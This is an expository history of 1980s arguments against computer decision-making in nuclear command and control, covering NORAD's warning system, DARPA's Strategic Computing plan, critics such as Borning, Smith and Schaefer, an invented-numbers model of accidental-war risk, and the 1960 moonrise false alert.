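# Objections of the 1980s to computer decision-making in military command

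## Computers in military command around 1980, and who objected

In the 1980s a number of computer scientists, strategists and peace researchers argued that computers should not make decisions in war. They mainly feared that a faulty program could help start a nuclear war, and they thought the danger was greatest where military plans rewarded whichever side acted first. By then the United States and the Soviet Union already depended on computers to guide missiles, analyse data from warning satellites and run military communications. Borning (1987), himself a critic, acknowledged in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that their forces could not do without computers, and the dispute was about how much more to rely on them.

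A *doctrine* is a military's settled rules for when and how it will use force. *Command, control and communications*, or C3, means the people, computers and links through which commanders warn and order their forces. A doctrine depends on C3 to carry it out, but around 1980 the two no longer matched in the United States. Presidential Directive 59, which President Carter signed in July 1980, codified a new nuclear doctrine called the "countervailing strategy". The Congressional Budget Office's *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (1981) explains the strategy's main implication, that an arsenal capable only of prompt, large-scale retaliation would no longer deter the Soviet Union. Yet GAO (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, found that defence officials interpreted the strategy's objectives differently and had not agreed on what C3 the strategy needed.

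### From the satellite to the president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) is the best public description of the American warning system. It describes how a warning passed through sensors, computers and command posts. The chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked the two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, to investigate a pair of false alerts in June 1980.

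Warning of a missile attack began with satellites that detected the infrared signature of a burning rocket motor seconds after launch. Computers took minutes to process the raw signal. Radars on the ground then tracked the missile. Those in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could detect a Soviet land-based missile within about 15 minutes of launch, and others watched the seas off the American coasts for missiles from submarines. The designers wanted evidence of both heat and a moving object so that officers could check an ambiguous reading from one kind of sensor against the other.

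The data went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, in a bunker under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers analysed it and sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and the newer submarine-warning radars also sent their data directly to these three posts, so duty officers there could compare it with NORAD's analysis. For all other sensors, they had only NORAD's analysis.

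When the data showed a possible threat, or was merely ambiguous, the four posts began a formal conference. There were three levels.

| Conference | Who took part | Purpose | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four posts | Judge whether the data showed a threat to North America | 1,622 in 1979; 2,228 in the first half of 1980 |
| Threat assessment | More senior people too, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Judge the nature of the threat; take first steps to protect the forces | Four in 1979 and 1980 |
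| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | Respond to a threat that persisted | None, ever |

Most of the conferences in the top row dealt with heat sources in the atmosphere or on the ground that resembled a missile, or with changes to the sensors themselves. Only 147 in those eighteen months concerned a possible threat to North America. That is still about two a week, which Hart and Goldwater accepted as a consequence of making the sensors sensitive enough not to miss a real launch.

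Commanders had little time to respond to a nuclear attack. A land-based missile from the Soviet Union took about 30 minutes to arrive. If the radars confirmed it halfway through its flight, about 15 minutes remained for the conferences, the president's decision and the order to the forces. A missile from a submarine could arrive much sooner, and might destroy many of the radars and command posts before the land-based missiles landed. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes one such warning. On 3 October 1979, William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, learned by telephone that a warning system had detected a submarine missile off Oregon. The alarm was false, but it left him wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

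The computers in the middle of this chain were old. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD had begun to network the separate warning systems in 1972. Its warning computers had been in service since 1966, and GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* describes an upgrade programme with delays, rising costs and inadequate performance. The system that came on line in 1979 was based on a 1968 concept. Borning learned from NORAD that even in 1984 its largest machines belonged to a series from the mid-1960s, which the manufacturer had designed mainly for batch processing, or working through queued jobs rather than following live events. Hart and Goldwater blamed the purchasing rules, under which the military bought warning computers the same way it bought payroll computers. A typical upgrade took five to seven years, and the senators wanted better computers sooner.

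### Four jobs for a computer

A computer can do four jobs in command. It can *sense*, turning signals into a picture of what is happening. It can *advise*, proposing what to do or forecasting what will follow. It can *decide*, meaning that its output settles what happens unless somebody intervenes. And it can *act*, steering a weapon or sending an order.

In 1980 military computers did much of the sensing and guided missiles and "smart" munitions once somebody had fired them, but people made the decisions. Hart and Goldwater wrote that Americans depended on computers for warning but "we are not controlled by them", because trained staff judged the data at every step and only they could direct a response.

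Computers had barely begun to advise commanders. *Strategic Computing* (1983), from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, says that the military's information systems supplied commanders with data but that none of them helped a commander generate options or weigh uncertain outcomes. DARPA was asking for money to fill this gap, so it had some reason to stress it, but nothing in the senators' account of the warning system contradicts its assessment.

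The boundaries between these jobs were less firm in practice. An officer at SAC who read a number of incoming missiles off a display was reading a program's conclusion. Until June 1980 he had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack, so the program's output came close to determining that one step. In an alert, the crews only started their engines so that the aircraft could escape. Sending them to attack required many further orders from senior civilian and military leaders. SAC afterwards told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

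### The Strategic Computing plan

In a plan dated 28 October 1983, DARPA proposed using computers for much more than sensing. It wanted a new generation of "machine intelligence" and expected to spend about $600 million on it in the first five years.

DARPA's case started from the failure of a computer-controlled radar in a recent conflict. The radar was supposed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre. The other side, which owned the same radar, sent in aircraft in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the midpoint of the group until it lost all of them. The forces in the field could see what was wrong but could not change the program, so engineers at home took several days to write and test a correction and fly it out. DARPA concluded that computers with inflexible logic were of limited value when the enemy did something new.

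The agency put much of its hope in *expert systems*, programs that apply if-then rules taken from human experts. Users could ask such a program to explain its reasoning and could quickly change its rules when circumstances changed. The objectors also worried that existing computers lacked these abilities, but they doubted that artificial intelligence would provide them.

DARPA chose three military applications to drive the research:

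- **An autonomous land vehicle.** It would plan its own route and travel up to 50 km across country, at speeds of up to 60 km/h, to reconnoitre an area and report back. Other vehicles of this class might carry supplies or deliver weapons. The navigation program would need about 6,500 rules and have to apply 7,000 of them a second, whereas existing expert systems averaged 2,000 rules and managed 50 to 100 a second. Vision was further behind: one university's experimental cart needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved along a corridor.
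- **A pilot's associate.** This was a set of expert systems for the cockpit of a combat aircraft, which would understand speech, watch for malfunctions and take over routine chores. It could also start certain actions by itself, if the pilot had arranged this beforehand.
- **A battle management system for an aircraft carrier and its escorts.** *Battle management* means software that merges reports, proposes courses of action and sends out orders during combat. This one would rank hypotheses about what the enemy intended, generate possible responses, simulate the outcome of each and explain its ranking. The commander would choose. The system would then write the plan, distribute it and monitor the results, and after each phase of the fighting it would revise its own rules.

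In terms of the four jobs, the vehicle would act, the associate would mostly advise, and the carrier system would advise and then pass on the orders. None of them would formally decide to open fire on its own. But the carrier's commander would choose from a list the machine had drawn up, based on its guess about the enemy and its forecast of the result, so much of the decision would have been made before he chose.

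For missile defence, by contrast, DARPA, the sponsor, expected that weapons would have to react so fast that "almost complete reliance" on automated systems was likely. It added that the factors bearing on the decisions would be very complex and unpredictable. Critics were worried about this same combination of heavy reliance on automation and unpredictable conditions.

It is debatable how seriously to take the military applications. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), a history of the main group of objectors, reports that DARPA's managers included the applications to satisfy generals and justify the programme to Congress. The budget is partly consistent with this. Of the $295 million DARPA planned to spend in the first three years, $48 million, about a sixth, was for applications, and more than half was for the underlying technology. However, DARPA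 also planned to increase spending on applications rapidly in the late 1980s, so critics who read it as a plan for weapons were reading it correctly.

People often confused Strategic Computing with the Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Reagan had announced in March of the same year and which the press called "Star Wars". That programme was solely for defence against nuclear missiles and had its own organisation within the Pentagon. It was far larger. Finn and DuPont put its cost at $22 billion over eight years, against $1 billion for Strategic Computing over a decade. The two overlapped, because a missile defence would need battle management software and DARPA listed missile defence among the uses of its research.

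### The objectors

The best-organised opposition came from inside the computing profession. In 1981 Severo Ornstein, who had worked on an early computerised air defence network, and colleagues at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center started a mailing list for people worried about nuclear war. Researchers from Stanford and elsewhere in the industry soon joined. The group chose the name Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility in the summer of 1982 and registered as a non-profit organisation early in 1983. It modelled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility, and at its peak, in 1988–89, it had 21 chapters and 3,100 paying members.

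Its members disagreed at first about whether to argue that using computers for nuclear war was wrong or that the systems would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, favoured the technical argument, on which computer scientists could speak as experts, and it shaped the group's early work. Ornstein, Smith and Lucy Suchman criticised Strategic Computing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. They argued that artificial intelligence, like any computer system, might act inappropriately in situations nobody had anticipated, and should therefore have no part in decisions with potentially devastating consequences.

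The group had allies who did not share all its views. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from an advisory panel on missile defence because he thought its goals unattainable. Jacky wrote an article on the software problem for *The Atlantic* in June 1985, and *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* lists it as the first in a popular publication, as far as he knew.

Paul Bracken and Bruce Blair, two scholars of nuclear command, were concerned more with the organisation of the forces than with the quality of the programs. Bracken argued that worldwide warning networks had become so large and complex that they could give a crisis a momentum of its own. Blair, a former missile launch officer and Defense Department official, testified that declared doctrine was a poor guide to what the forces were ready to do. Borning, a computer scientist, drew on both.

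Opposition also came from the political left, where radical science magazines such as *Science for the People* treated military research as a political matter. Some critics thought the money was misspent. Newman (1984), in *Strategic Computing in the New York Review of Books*, told readers of an online forum on artificial intelligence that Emma Rothschild, in the *New York Review of Books*, had cited Strategic Computing as an example of misdirected economic policy.

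### The defenders

Defenders of the systems did not all defend the same thing. Officials responsible for missile warning relied on the people in the chain. Defense Secretary Harold Brown conceded to President Carter in a secret 1980 memo, which Time quoted decades later, that the automated parts of the system might occasionally generate misleading indications, but he saw "no chance" of any irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. His argument supports using computers to sense while people decide, but not handing the decision to computers.

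The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a system that could launch a limited number of missiles on satellite evidence of a massive attack. It would be enabled if American submarines ever became vulnerable. General Ellis of the Strategic Air Command wanted to keep the option of firing on warning because the enemy could never be certain that the United States would not use it.

Strategic Computing had broad support among computer scientists, including some at the same Xerox laboratory where the opposition had begun. Supporters saw a chance to change their field for generations. They also had a stake in it, since the military was the main funder of computer science in the United States, and some members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility lost professional opportunities by opposing the program.

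DARPA claimed that intelligent weapons would make war less likely. The United States expected to face opponents with more troops and equipment. The agency reasoned that if smarter machines allowed a smaller force to hold off a massed attack, an enemy would have less to gain from attacking, and the threshold for a major conflict would rise.

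## The argument that computers make an aggressive doctrine more dangerous

The critics rejected DARPA's claim that smarter machines would make a major war less likely. They expected the reverse, above all where a military already planned to act quickly. Their reasoning rests on four premises:

1. Programs fail on events that nobody foresaw.
2. Automation removes the people who would catch the failure, or the time they need to catch it.
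3. Opposing forces react to each other's errors.
4. An aggressive doctrine turns an uncaught error into the use of force sooner than a patient doctrine does.

The argument's conclusion, *amplification*, is that automation adds more danger under an aggressive doctrine than under a patient one. Someone could believe that military computers and aggressive doctrines are both dangerous without accepting amplification, because the two dangers might simply add up. A given computer would then add as much danger under a patient doctrine as under an aggressive one.

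### Who asserted which premise

Borning asserted all four in different parts of his article. He thought the hardest problem in building a command system was the *specification*, which states what a program must do in each circumstance, because its writers cannot list circumstances they have not thought of. He made the point about time in discussing "data fusion", software that merges reports from many sensors into one picture. Militaries wanted it because they had too much data to merge by hand, and for the same reason people would have less and less time to check the result. He followed Bracken on opposing forces, treating the American and Soviet warning systems as a single system whose halves became more tightly coupled as tension rose. He also warned that *launch on warning*, which means firing retaliatory missiles on sensor evidence before any enemy warhead has exploded, would force both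 countries to rely even more on their computers.

Other critics asserted one or two of the premises. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman concentrated on unanticipated situations. Schaefer's 1981 article "Launch On Warning", in *Science for the People*, was more concerned with the loss of time to decide and the hair trigger. Most versions of launch on warning gave the president a veto, but Schaefer called it "nearly useless" because he could not make even a technically informed decision in the time available, let alone a politically informed one. She also cited Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, who had objected as early as 1969 to leaving the decision to a "preprogrammed President".

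This section reconstructs the full argument from these separate points. The critics usually divided the subject by weapon system or by technology. RISKS Digest (1987), an online forum about the dangers of computers, printed the contents of their joint book, *Computers in Battle*, that October. None of the book's eleven chapters has "doctrine" in its title. Borning wrote the chapter on nuclear war, Jacky the one on Strategic Computing, Parnas the one on how far anyone could trust computers in weapons, and Tom Athanasiou the one on artificial intelligence.

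Borning came closest to making the whole argument in his conclusion. He was more worried about a combination of an international crisis, mutually reinforcing alerts, bad design, computer failure and human error than about an isolated computer error, which he did not think was a main cause of nuclear risk in 1987. He added that pressure for launch on warning was making matters worse. But he never compared how much danger the same computer would add under different doctrines, and the claim that computers amplify a doctrine's danger depends on that comparison.

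### What counts as aggressive

An *aggressive doctrine* here is one that rewards acting first, fast or deep in enemy territory, whatever its declared purpose. In everyday use, an aggressive military is one that intends to attack, but the critics' argument needs a different meaning because a computer error can start a war that nobody intended.

Launch on warning is a plan for retaliation, so the other side has to attack first, or appear to. Schaefer pointed out that a country adopting it would gain politically by appearing interested only in defence. Garwin had a more substantial reason for thinking it peaceful. If the missiles would fly only after a massive Soviet attack, there would be no point in aiming them at Soviet silos, which would be empty by then. The system would therefore give the United States no ability to strike first, and Garwin thought this moral advantage worth some risk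 of error. But the danger of a false alert depends on when the missiles are launched, not where they are aimed. Launch on warning is still aggressive under the definition, because a force that has to launch before the enemy's warheads arrive cannot wait to find out whether they exist.

Missile defence was defensive in name, but it demanded even more speed. Borning noted that the planned system would have to attack Soviet missiles within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch, which left national leaders virtually no chance to decide anything. Judged by the speed it required, it too was aggressive. Borning accepted that activating it by mistake would be less serious in itself than firing a nuclear missile by mistake. But it would still be dangerous, because the defence would probably be linked to the rest of the nuclear forces, some of the proposed defensive weapons were themselves nuclear,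 and an interceptor launched from a submarine could look like the start of an attack.

Blair proposed, as a long-term goal, a doctrine of waiting a day before retaliating. This doctrine is patient under the definition, though the retaliation might be just as destructive as a prompt one. The term "aggressive" therefore does not describe how much destruction a doctrine threatens.

Borning suggested placing retaliation policies on a spectrum by how long a country waits once it believes that an attack is imminent or under way. This makes aggressiveness a matter of degree, which is more realistic than sorting doctrines into two categories. But the spectrum covers only speed, and an army could wait a week and then strike far behind the front. The argument therefore still needs to explain why a doctrine of deep attack would lead an army to use force sooner after an error.

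### An example with invented numbers

Simple arithmetic shows what amplification means and what it depends on. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the yearly risk of a war by mistake is the product of three things:

**yearly risk = false alerts per year × chance that nobody catches one × chance that doctrine turns an uncaught one into force**

A *false alert* is a warning of attack when there is no attack. In this example, one serious false alert occurs each year. Experienced staff fail to recognize 1 in 100 as false, and an automated system fails to recognize 10 in 100. Under a patient doctrine, an uncaught alert leads to the use of force 1 time in 1,000, because there is still time for the mistake to become obvious. Under a prompt doctrine, it leads to the use of force 1 time in 10.

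| Doctrine | Yearly risk with staff | Yearly risk when automated | Added by automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Prompt | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

Automation multiplies the risk by ten in both rows, but the increase is a hundred times larger under the prompt doctrine (0.009) than under the patient one (0.00009). The absolute increase matters more than the ratio because it determines how many more wars to expect. Over forty years, automation would raise the chance of at least one accidental war from about 0.04% to 0.4% under the patient doctrine, and from about 4% to 33% under the prompt one.

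Now suppose that the automated system is better than the staff and misses only 1 false alert in 1,000. Automation then *reduces* the yearly risk, by 0.000009 under the patient doctrine and by 0.0009 under the prompt one. The benefit is again a hundred times larger under the prompt doctrine. The reason is clear from the formula for the change:

**change in risk = false alerts × chance of force × (automated miss rate − staff miss rate)**

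The doctrine affects only the size of this change. Whether automation helps or harms depends entirely on the two miss rates. The argument therefore rests on the premises that programs fail on unforeseen events and that automation removes the people who would catch the failure. If those premises are false, a country with a hair-trigger doctrine has the most to gain from automation.

Some people think these claims are false, or will become false. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Horowitz (2026) points out that tired, angry or badly trained people make fatal mistakes in war, and that algorithms might do better. But he also notes that nobody has a large dataset of real nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train a detection algorithm on simulated ones. This would make it hard to know which of the two automated miss rates was correct.

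That uncertainty counts against automation even if the optimists are probably right. Under the prompt doctrine, automation lowers a country's risk by 0.0009 if the true miss rate is 1 in 1,000 and raises it by 0.009 if the rate is 1 in 10. Since the possible increase is ten times the possible reduction, the country would need to be more than about 91% confident in the lower rate for automation to reduce its expected risk. The patient doctrine requires the same confidence, but being wrong would raise the risk by only a hundredth as much.

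The example leaves out the premise that opposing forces react to each other's errors. Suppose every false alert has an even chance of provoking another, because the enemy sees bomber crews running to their aircraft and raises its own readiness. One original alert then leads to an average of two in total (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), and every figure in the table doubles. If the chance of provoking another is 9 in 10, the average is ten. The risk rises slowly at first and then very steeply as each side becomes more likely to react to the other's alerts.

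Borning expected that in a crisis officers would be less ready to dismiss a warning as a computer error. He also thought that a country with a launch-on-warning policy would almost certainly activate it only in a crisis. The chance of missing an error and the chance of acting on it would then rise together, so multiplying their yearly averages would understate the risk.

A stronger claim is that a prompt doctrine *raises* the miss rate by leaving less time to notice faults. Duty officers needed 3 minutes and 12 seconds to cancel the false alert of 3 June 1980, and Borning credited the procedures with giving them enough time to notice the fault. Procedures that allowed less time might not have done so.

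This claim strengthens the case against the prompt doctrine, but it can weaken the case against the computer. If hurried staff miss 5 false alerts in 100 instead of 1, the yearly risk with staff under the prompt doctrine rises from 0.001 to 0.005, so automation adds only 0.005 rather than 0.009. If the staff have no time to check anything, replacing them makes no difference to the risk. The amplification argument remains as strong only if automated systems also get worse when time is short, for example because they depend on a supervisor who needs time to notice that something is wrong.

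### Does the doctrine lead to the computer, or the computer to the doctrine?

The example treats doctrine and automation as separate choices. In practice each can bring about the other.

A doctrine can create a need for automation. Borning described the pressure for launch on warning as a symptom of deeper problems. American strategists considered missiles and command posts at known, fixed locations an essential part of the nuclear forces, and they regarded the growing vulnerability of these targets to new weapons as urgent. This left less time for decisions in a crisis and so increased reliance on computers. Schaefer likewise traced the problem to the goal of protecting land-based missiles. She thought the goal was mistaken because two-thirds of American nuclear forces were on submarines and bombers and would remain even if a Soviet attack destroyed most of the missiles in their silos.

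Supporters of missile defence acknowledged the same pressure but welcomed it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Harvest and Seedtime in C3I*, an officer said that the Strategic Defense Initiative "pushes battle management as far as you can push it", and that this included artificial intelligence. The magazine expected the work to advance military electronics in general.

Recent writers on AI make a similar prediction about second-strike forces, the weapons that a country expects to have left after an enemy attack. Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, suggests that countries which doubt these forces would survive, such as North Korea or perhaps China, may be more inclined to automate their launch procedures. Horowitz expects that the more confident countries are in their second strike, the fewer dangerous risks they will take with AI. Both rely mainly on reasoning,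 and Horowitz says it is too early for evidence to settle how AI will affect nuclear stability. Johnson also suggests a motive that has little to do with speed: an authoritarian government that fears a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that fewer people need to be involved.

If a prompt doctrine does create the need for automation, a country that became worried about its missiles would tend to adopt both. It would move from the safest of the four combinations in the table, a patient doctrine with staff, to the most dangerous, a prompt doctrine with automation. With the invented numbers, its risk would rise a thousandfold, from 0.00001 to 0.01 a year.

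Horowitz also describes the main reason to doubt that countries would make this move. Militaries want their systems to work and test them strictly, and leaders dislike giving up control over whether a conflict escalates. He therefore thinks a military is unlikely to fully automate early warning. However, he allows that a military that feared *decapitation*, an attack on its leaders and their C3, might in theory be more likely to do it. That exception is important because such a military would also have the most reason to adopt a prompt doctrine.

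Automation can also make a doctrine look workable for the first time. Nobody could seriously plan to launch missiles on warning without computers to process the satellite data within minutes. Randall Forsberg, who directed a research institute on disarmament, told Schaefer that she did not expect the United States ever to build a totally automated launch-on-warning system. She did expect smoother procedures for evaluating and responding to a warning, which would sometimes allow the United States to launch missiles while under attack. Schaefer concluded that launch on warning might arrive gradually, without anyone choosing it.

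Officials who opposed launch on warning did not reassure Schaefer. William Perry, who had recently left his post as the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, was enthusiastic about military electronics but said that launch on warning "amounts to turning over the decision to start World War III." He also wanted to protect land-based missiles at high cost. Schaefer thought somebody might one day use the electronics he was promoting to carry out the policy he opposed. This is speculation, but it identifies a real weakness in relying on the intentions of whoever buys the equipment.

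A doctrine that develops in this way is hard to challenge. Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued to stop the United States from firing missiles as soon as computers decided that it was under attack. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility backed him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), a federal appeals court rejected the suit because there was no evidence that the government had officially adopted such a policy. Yet by Blair's account, the forces were in practice set up to carry it out.

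One country's automation can change another country's doctrine. Horowitz describes the fear that AI will make conventional war so fast that a country could lose before its leaders had time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Even a country with no AI of its own might respond by adopting launch on warning or *pre-delegation*, which means authorising lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons.

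The right policy depends on whether the doctrine creates a need for computers or the computers make the doctrine tempting. If the doctrine creates the need, cancelling a computer program leaves the pressure to act quickly in place, and officers may have to hurry without it. If the computers create the temptation, a promise to keep a patient doctrine is less reliable once the equipment for a prompt one exists. The two can also reinforce each other, in which case a government would have to change both.

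### Is the doctrine alone to blame?

Some opponents of launch on warning thought that the emphasis on computers missed the point. Schaefer cited computer errors, but argued that only a fundamental change in strategic policy would end the threat. She had a practical reason to distrust the technical argument, because readers who learned only that the computers were unreliable could end up supporting another weapon she opposed, the MX, a large new missile that would move between shelters. After the false alert of June 1980, *The Economist* called launch on warning "madness" and concluded that the United States should build the MX.

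The invented numbers partly support her argument. An automated system under a prompt doctrine has a yearly risk of 0.01. Bringing back the staff lowers the risk to 0.001, while keeping the computer and switching to the patient doctrine lowers it to 0.0001. A government that could make only one of these changes should therefore change the doctrine. Her remark about the veto strengthens the case for doing so, because people who have no time to judge a warning provide little protection.

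The computer can still contribute to the danger. A doctrine of prompt response leads to a mistaken response only if there is a false alert and nobody catches it, so all three terms in the formula have to be above zero and none is solely to blame. Governments also find doctrine hard to change. Presidents of both parties wanted the land, sea and air parts of the nuclear force all to be able to retaliate. While that remained so, engineers and officers could still affect the miss rate, the share of false alerts that nobody catches.

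Borning wanted better computers, but thought that no number of improvements could ensure that they would always work. He called the threat of nuclear war a political problem that needed a political solution. His disagreement with Schaefer is therefore mostly about emphasis.

### Computers that steady a crisis

Another objection is that computers can make war less likely, and the critics accepted several examples. Borning praised permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code from a higher authority. By 1987 the United States had installed them on all its nuclear weapons except the missiles on submarines. He also noted that computers were essential for checking whether countries kept to arms control treaties, and could be important in a future crisis control centre.

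The argument that computers make an aggressive doctrine more dangerous gives no reason to oppose these uses, because none of them requires a computer to decide that an attack has begun. A lock adds a step before anyone can use force. Treaty monitoring gives analysts evidence to examine before a crisis, when a missile's flight time does not limit their time. A crisis centre would help people to communicate.

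Faster detection is harder to judge, because it could support either a patient or a prompt doctrine. Horowitz argues that an algorithm which recognised a launch sooner could give leaders more time to think and so reduce the pressure to decide hastily. That seems right if leaders use the extra minutes to check the warning, but the gain in safety could disappear if their military uses them to make launch on warning practicable.

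Horowitz also suggests that uncrewed aircraft or submarines carrying nuclear weapons could give a country with a small arsenal less reason to fire early. They could stay out for months, so the country would have less reason to fear losing all its weapons in a first strike. In the example, this would move the country towards the patient row. But there would be no crew on board to use their judgement if something went wrong. Horowitz expects most countries to avoid such weapons if they would reduce control, though Russia may be a large exception.

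Coded locks can stop a random signal or a rogue officer, but not a president who has the right code and believes a false warning. In defending his launch system, Garwin calculated that even if a missile received a thousand random signals a minute, the chance of one matching the firing code would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the calculation in a narrow sense, but called it "most misleading" because it ignored everything else that could go wrong.

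## Events nobody foresaw and systems nobody could test

Garwin's calculation covered a failure he had foreseen, a stray signal that happened to match the firing code. The critics were more worried about failures nobody had foreseen. Their favourite example was from 5 October 1960, when the radar station at Thule, in Greenland, picked up the rising moon and reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. According to Borning, the warning system at NORAD indicated a massive attack with a certainty of 99.9%.

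### The moonrise alert

Smith (1985) explains in *The Limits of Correctness* that the officers who conferred about the warning doubted it because the station was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Thompson, in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, reports that a Canadian air marshal took 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false. By then a land-based missile would have been at least halfway to its target. The first attempt to override the error failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

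The fault lay in the specification. The program had to interpret radar echoes, so its designers had to describe a missile attack in terms of echoes and state what the system should do whenever echoes fitted that description. The moon rose where missiles would have risen, and its echoes fitted. The design did not distinguish the two cases because nobody had thought of the moon. The 99.9% figure presumably measured how closely the echoes matched the description of an attack, and could not have included the chance that the description was wrong.

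This could happen without anything breaking. Thompson, who wrote with a British group called Computing and Social Responsibility, distinguished the hardware and software from the whole system, which includes the computer's connections to the outside world and the people who work with it. He was willing to assume that the hardware was reliable and that the software did exactly what its specification required. His everyday example was a program that bills customers for the units they have used minus the units they have paid for. A customer who has used no more units gets a bill for £0.00. The program has followed its rule, but its designers would not have wanted it to send a bill in that case.

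Finn and DuPont report that Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility opposed both Strategic Computing and missile defence because the software was likely to contain errors. The objection about unforeseen events is more fundamental. Better engineering can reduce the number of errors, but even a program with none would have reported the moon as an attack if its specification did not mention the moon.

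### What a proof of correctness proves

Some computer scientists hoped to eliminate programming errors through *program verification*, in which a person or a computer proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. According to Smith, the Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on the technique over ten years, and General Electric wanted to use it on the programs in its washing machines. Smith concluded that such a proof would not have prevented the alert of 1960.

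A specification states what result a program should produce, and the program states how to produce it. Smith's example is a program that splits a number C into two factors. The specification might read:

**Given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C.**

Suppose a programmer writes the program and proves that it meets this specification. The programmer then enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The proof was valid, since 1 × 14 is 14, but the programmer forgot to exclude 1 and the number itself as factors. Adding the condition that neither factor may be 1 still allows −1 and −14. The proof could not have revealed either omission, because it shows only that the program meets the specification as written.

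Smith argued that designers base both a program and its specification on a *model*, a simplified description of the part of the world that the system deals with. A proof can show that the program and specification are consistent with each other, but not that the model fits the world, and Smith thought that no existing theory could show that. The 1960 system had gone wrong because its model did not fit the world. He wanted computer scientists to call what they proved "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

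Every model has to leave things out, even if more careful designers might have remembered the moon. Smith imagined ordering a refrigerator under a contract so precise that the buyer would be happy with any machine that satisfied it. The buyer could easily specify the temperature, power consumption and price, but would probably not think to add that the refrigerator must weigh less than a ton or must not fling out projectiles when opened. Human suppliers fill such gaps with common sense, which the programs of 1985 lacked.

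One possible reply is to include the system's surroundings in the specification. In *Correctness by Construction*, a 2020 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, David Crocker suggests adding a model of the external physical system, so that engineers can prove things about the software and its surroundings together. This should help where engineers understand the surroundings well, as they do with a pump or brakes. A model for missile warning would still omit the moon unless somebody thought to include it. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist quoted by the blogger egdaylight, writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, proving that software meets its requirements would not prevent most of these accidents.

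Proofs were also limited in practice, and in 1985 the longest programs anyone had proved correct were several hundred lines long. Borning noted that researchers had proved the correctness of simple compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, but that the programs analysing satellite data for missile warning were well beyond them. Smith added that nobody could prove much about how people would behave. A designer who wanted a proof therefore had a reason to leave people out of the system, even though people had recognised that the 1960 alert was false.

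Thompson went too far in concluding that nobody would ever be able to build a reliable automatic system for launch on warning. Every specification is incomplete, but a system may still fail rarely or never, because the circumstances its specification omits may never arise. People also reason from partial models, as Smith stressed, so incompleteness alone is no reason to prefer people to computers.

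The argument does show that nobody can study a system's program and specification and work out how often it will fail. In the example with invented numbers, automation needed 91% confidence in a low miss rate. A proof of correctness therefore cannot supply that confidence, which would have to come from experience.

### DARPA's case for machines that adapt

DARPA agreed that computers failed in circumstances nobody had foreseen. The radar that lost track of four aircraft when they split up had failed, like the radar at Thule, because its designers had not anticipated what it would encounter. DARPA added that military situations were rapidly becoming less predictable, which would often force leaders to rely solely on their people. The critics would have left the decisions to people, but DARPA pointed out that people in combat were often overloaded with information and had to make complex decisions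 very quickly. It therefore wanted machines that could help in unanticipated situations too.

"Adaptive" could describe a machine that people can correct quickly after it fails, or one that responds properly the first time something new happens. Expert systems offered quick correction, which would have helped with the radar. DARPA called the solution to the radar problem "simple from a logical viewpoint", and soldiers who could edit the rules themselves might have applied it within hours rather than days.

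But nobody knew which rule to add until the enemy's tactic had succeeded at least once. An army can survive losing track of four aircraft, but a machine making nuclear decisions would have to respond properly the first time. A country that launched its missiles at the Soviet Union because of the moon would have no chance to correct the program afterwards.

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman doubted that artificial intelligence could handle the uncertainty of battle. Their assessment, reprinted in Computers and People (1985), summarizes DARPA's argument that the military needs more powerful computers. In this argument, faster battles make commanders rely on computers, but existing computers cannot handle the uncertainty, so commanders have to rely on people, who cannot cope with the complexity without computers. DARPA's argument did not show that good enough computers could be built. The critics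 replied that there might be no way to make reliable decisions in such conditions, with computers or with people.

The critics doubted expert systems mainly because of common sense, which DARPA listed among the kinds of knowledge such systems could codify. They pointed out that when you direct a friend to your house, you do not mention fallen trees, accidents or flat tyres, because the friend will use a lifetime of experience to deal with them. Nobody knows in advance which part of that experience will be relevant, and people rarely notice that they are using it, so it is very hard to write down as rules. The critics thought that the expert systems of the time had less common sense than a small child, so an unanticipated event could make one behave as strangely as any other program.

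Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought that expert systems would be worse than ordinary programs in this respect. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reports that he cited the moon echo in criticising their use in missile defence, and argued that they greatly magnified the potential for similar errors. He also worried that they isolated experts from the unforeseen consequences of their decisions. Unlike a general who is present when a plan goes wrong and can change it, an expert who supplied a rule years earlier may never hear that a computer has misapplied it.

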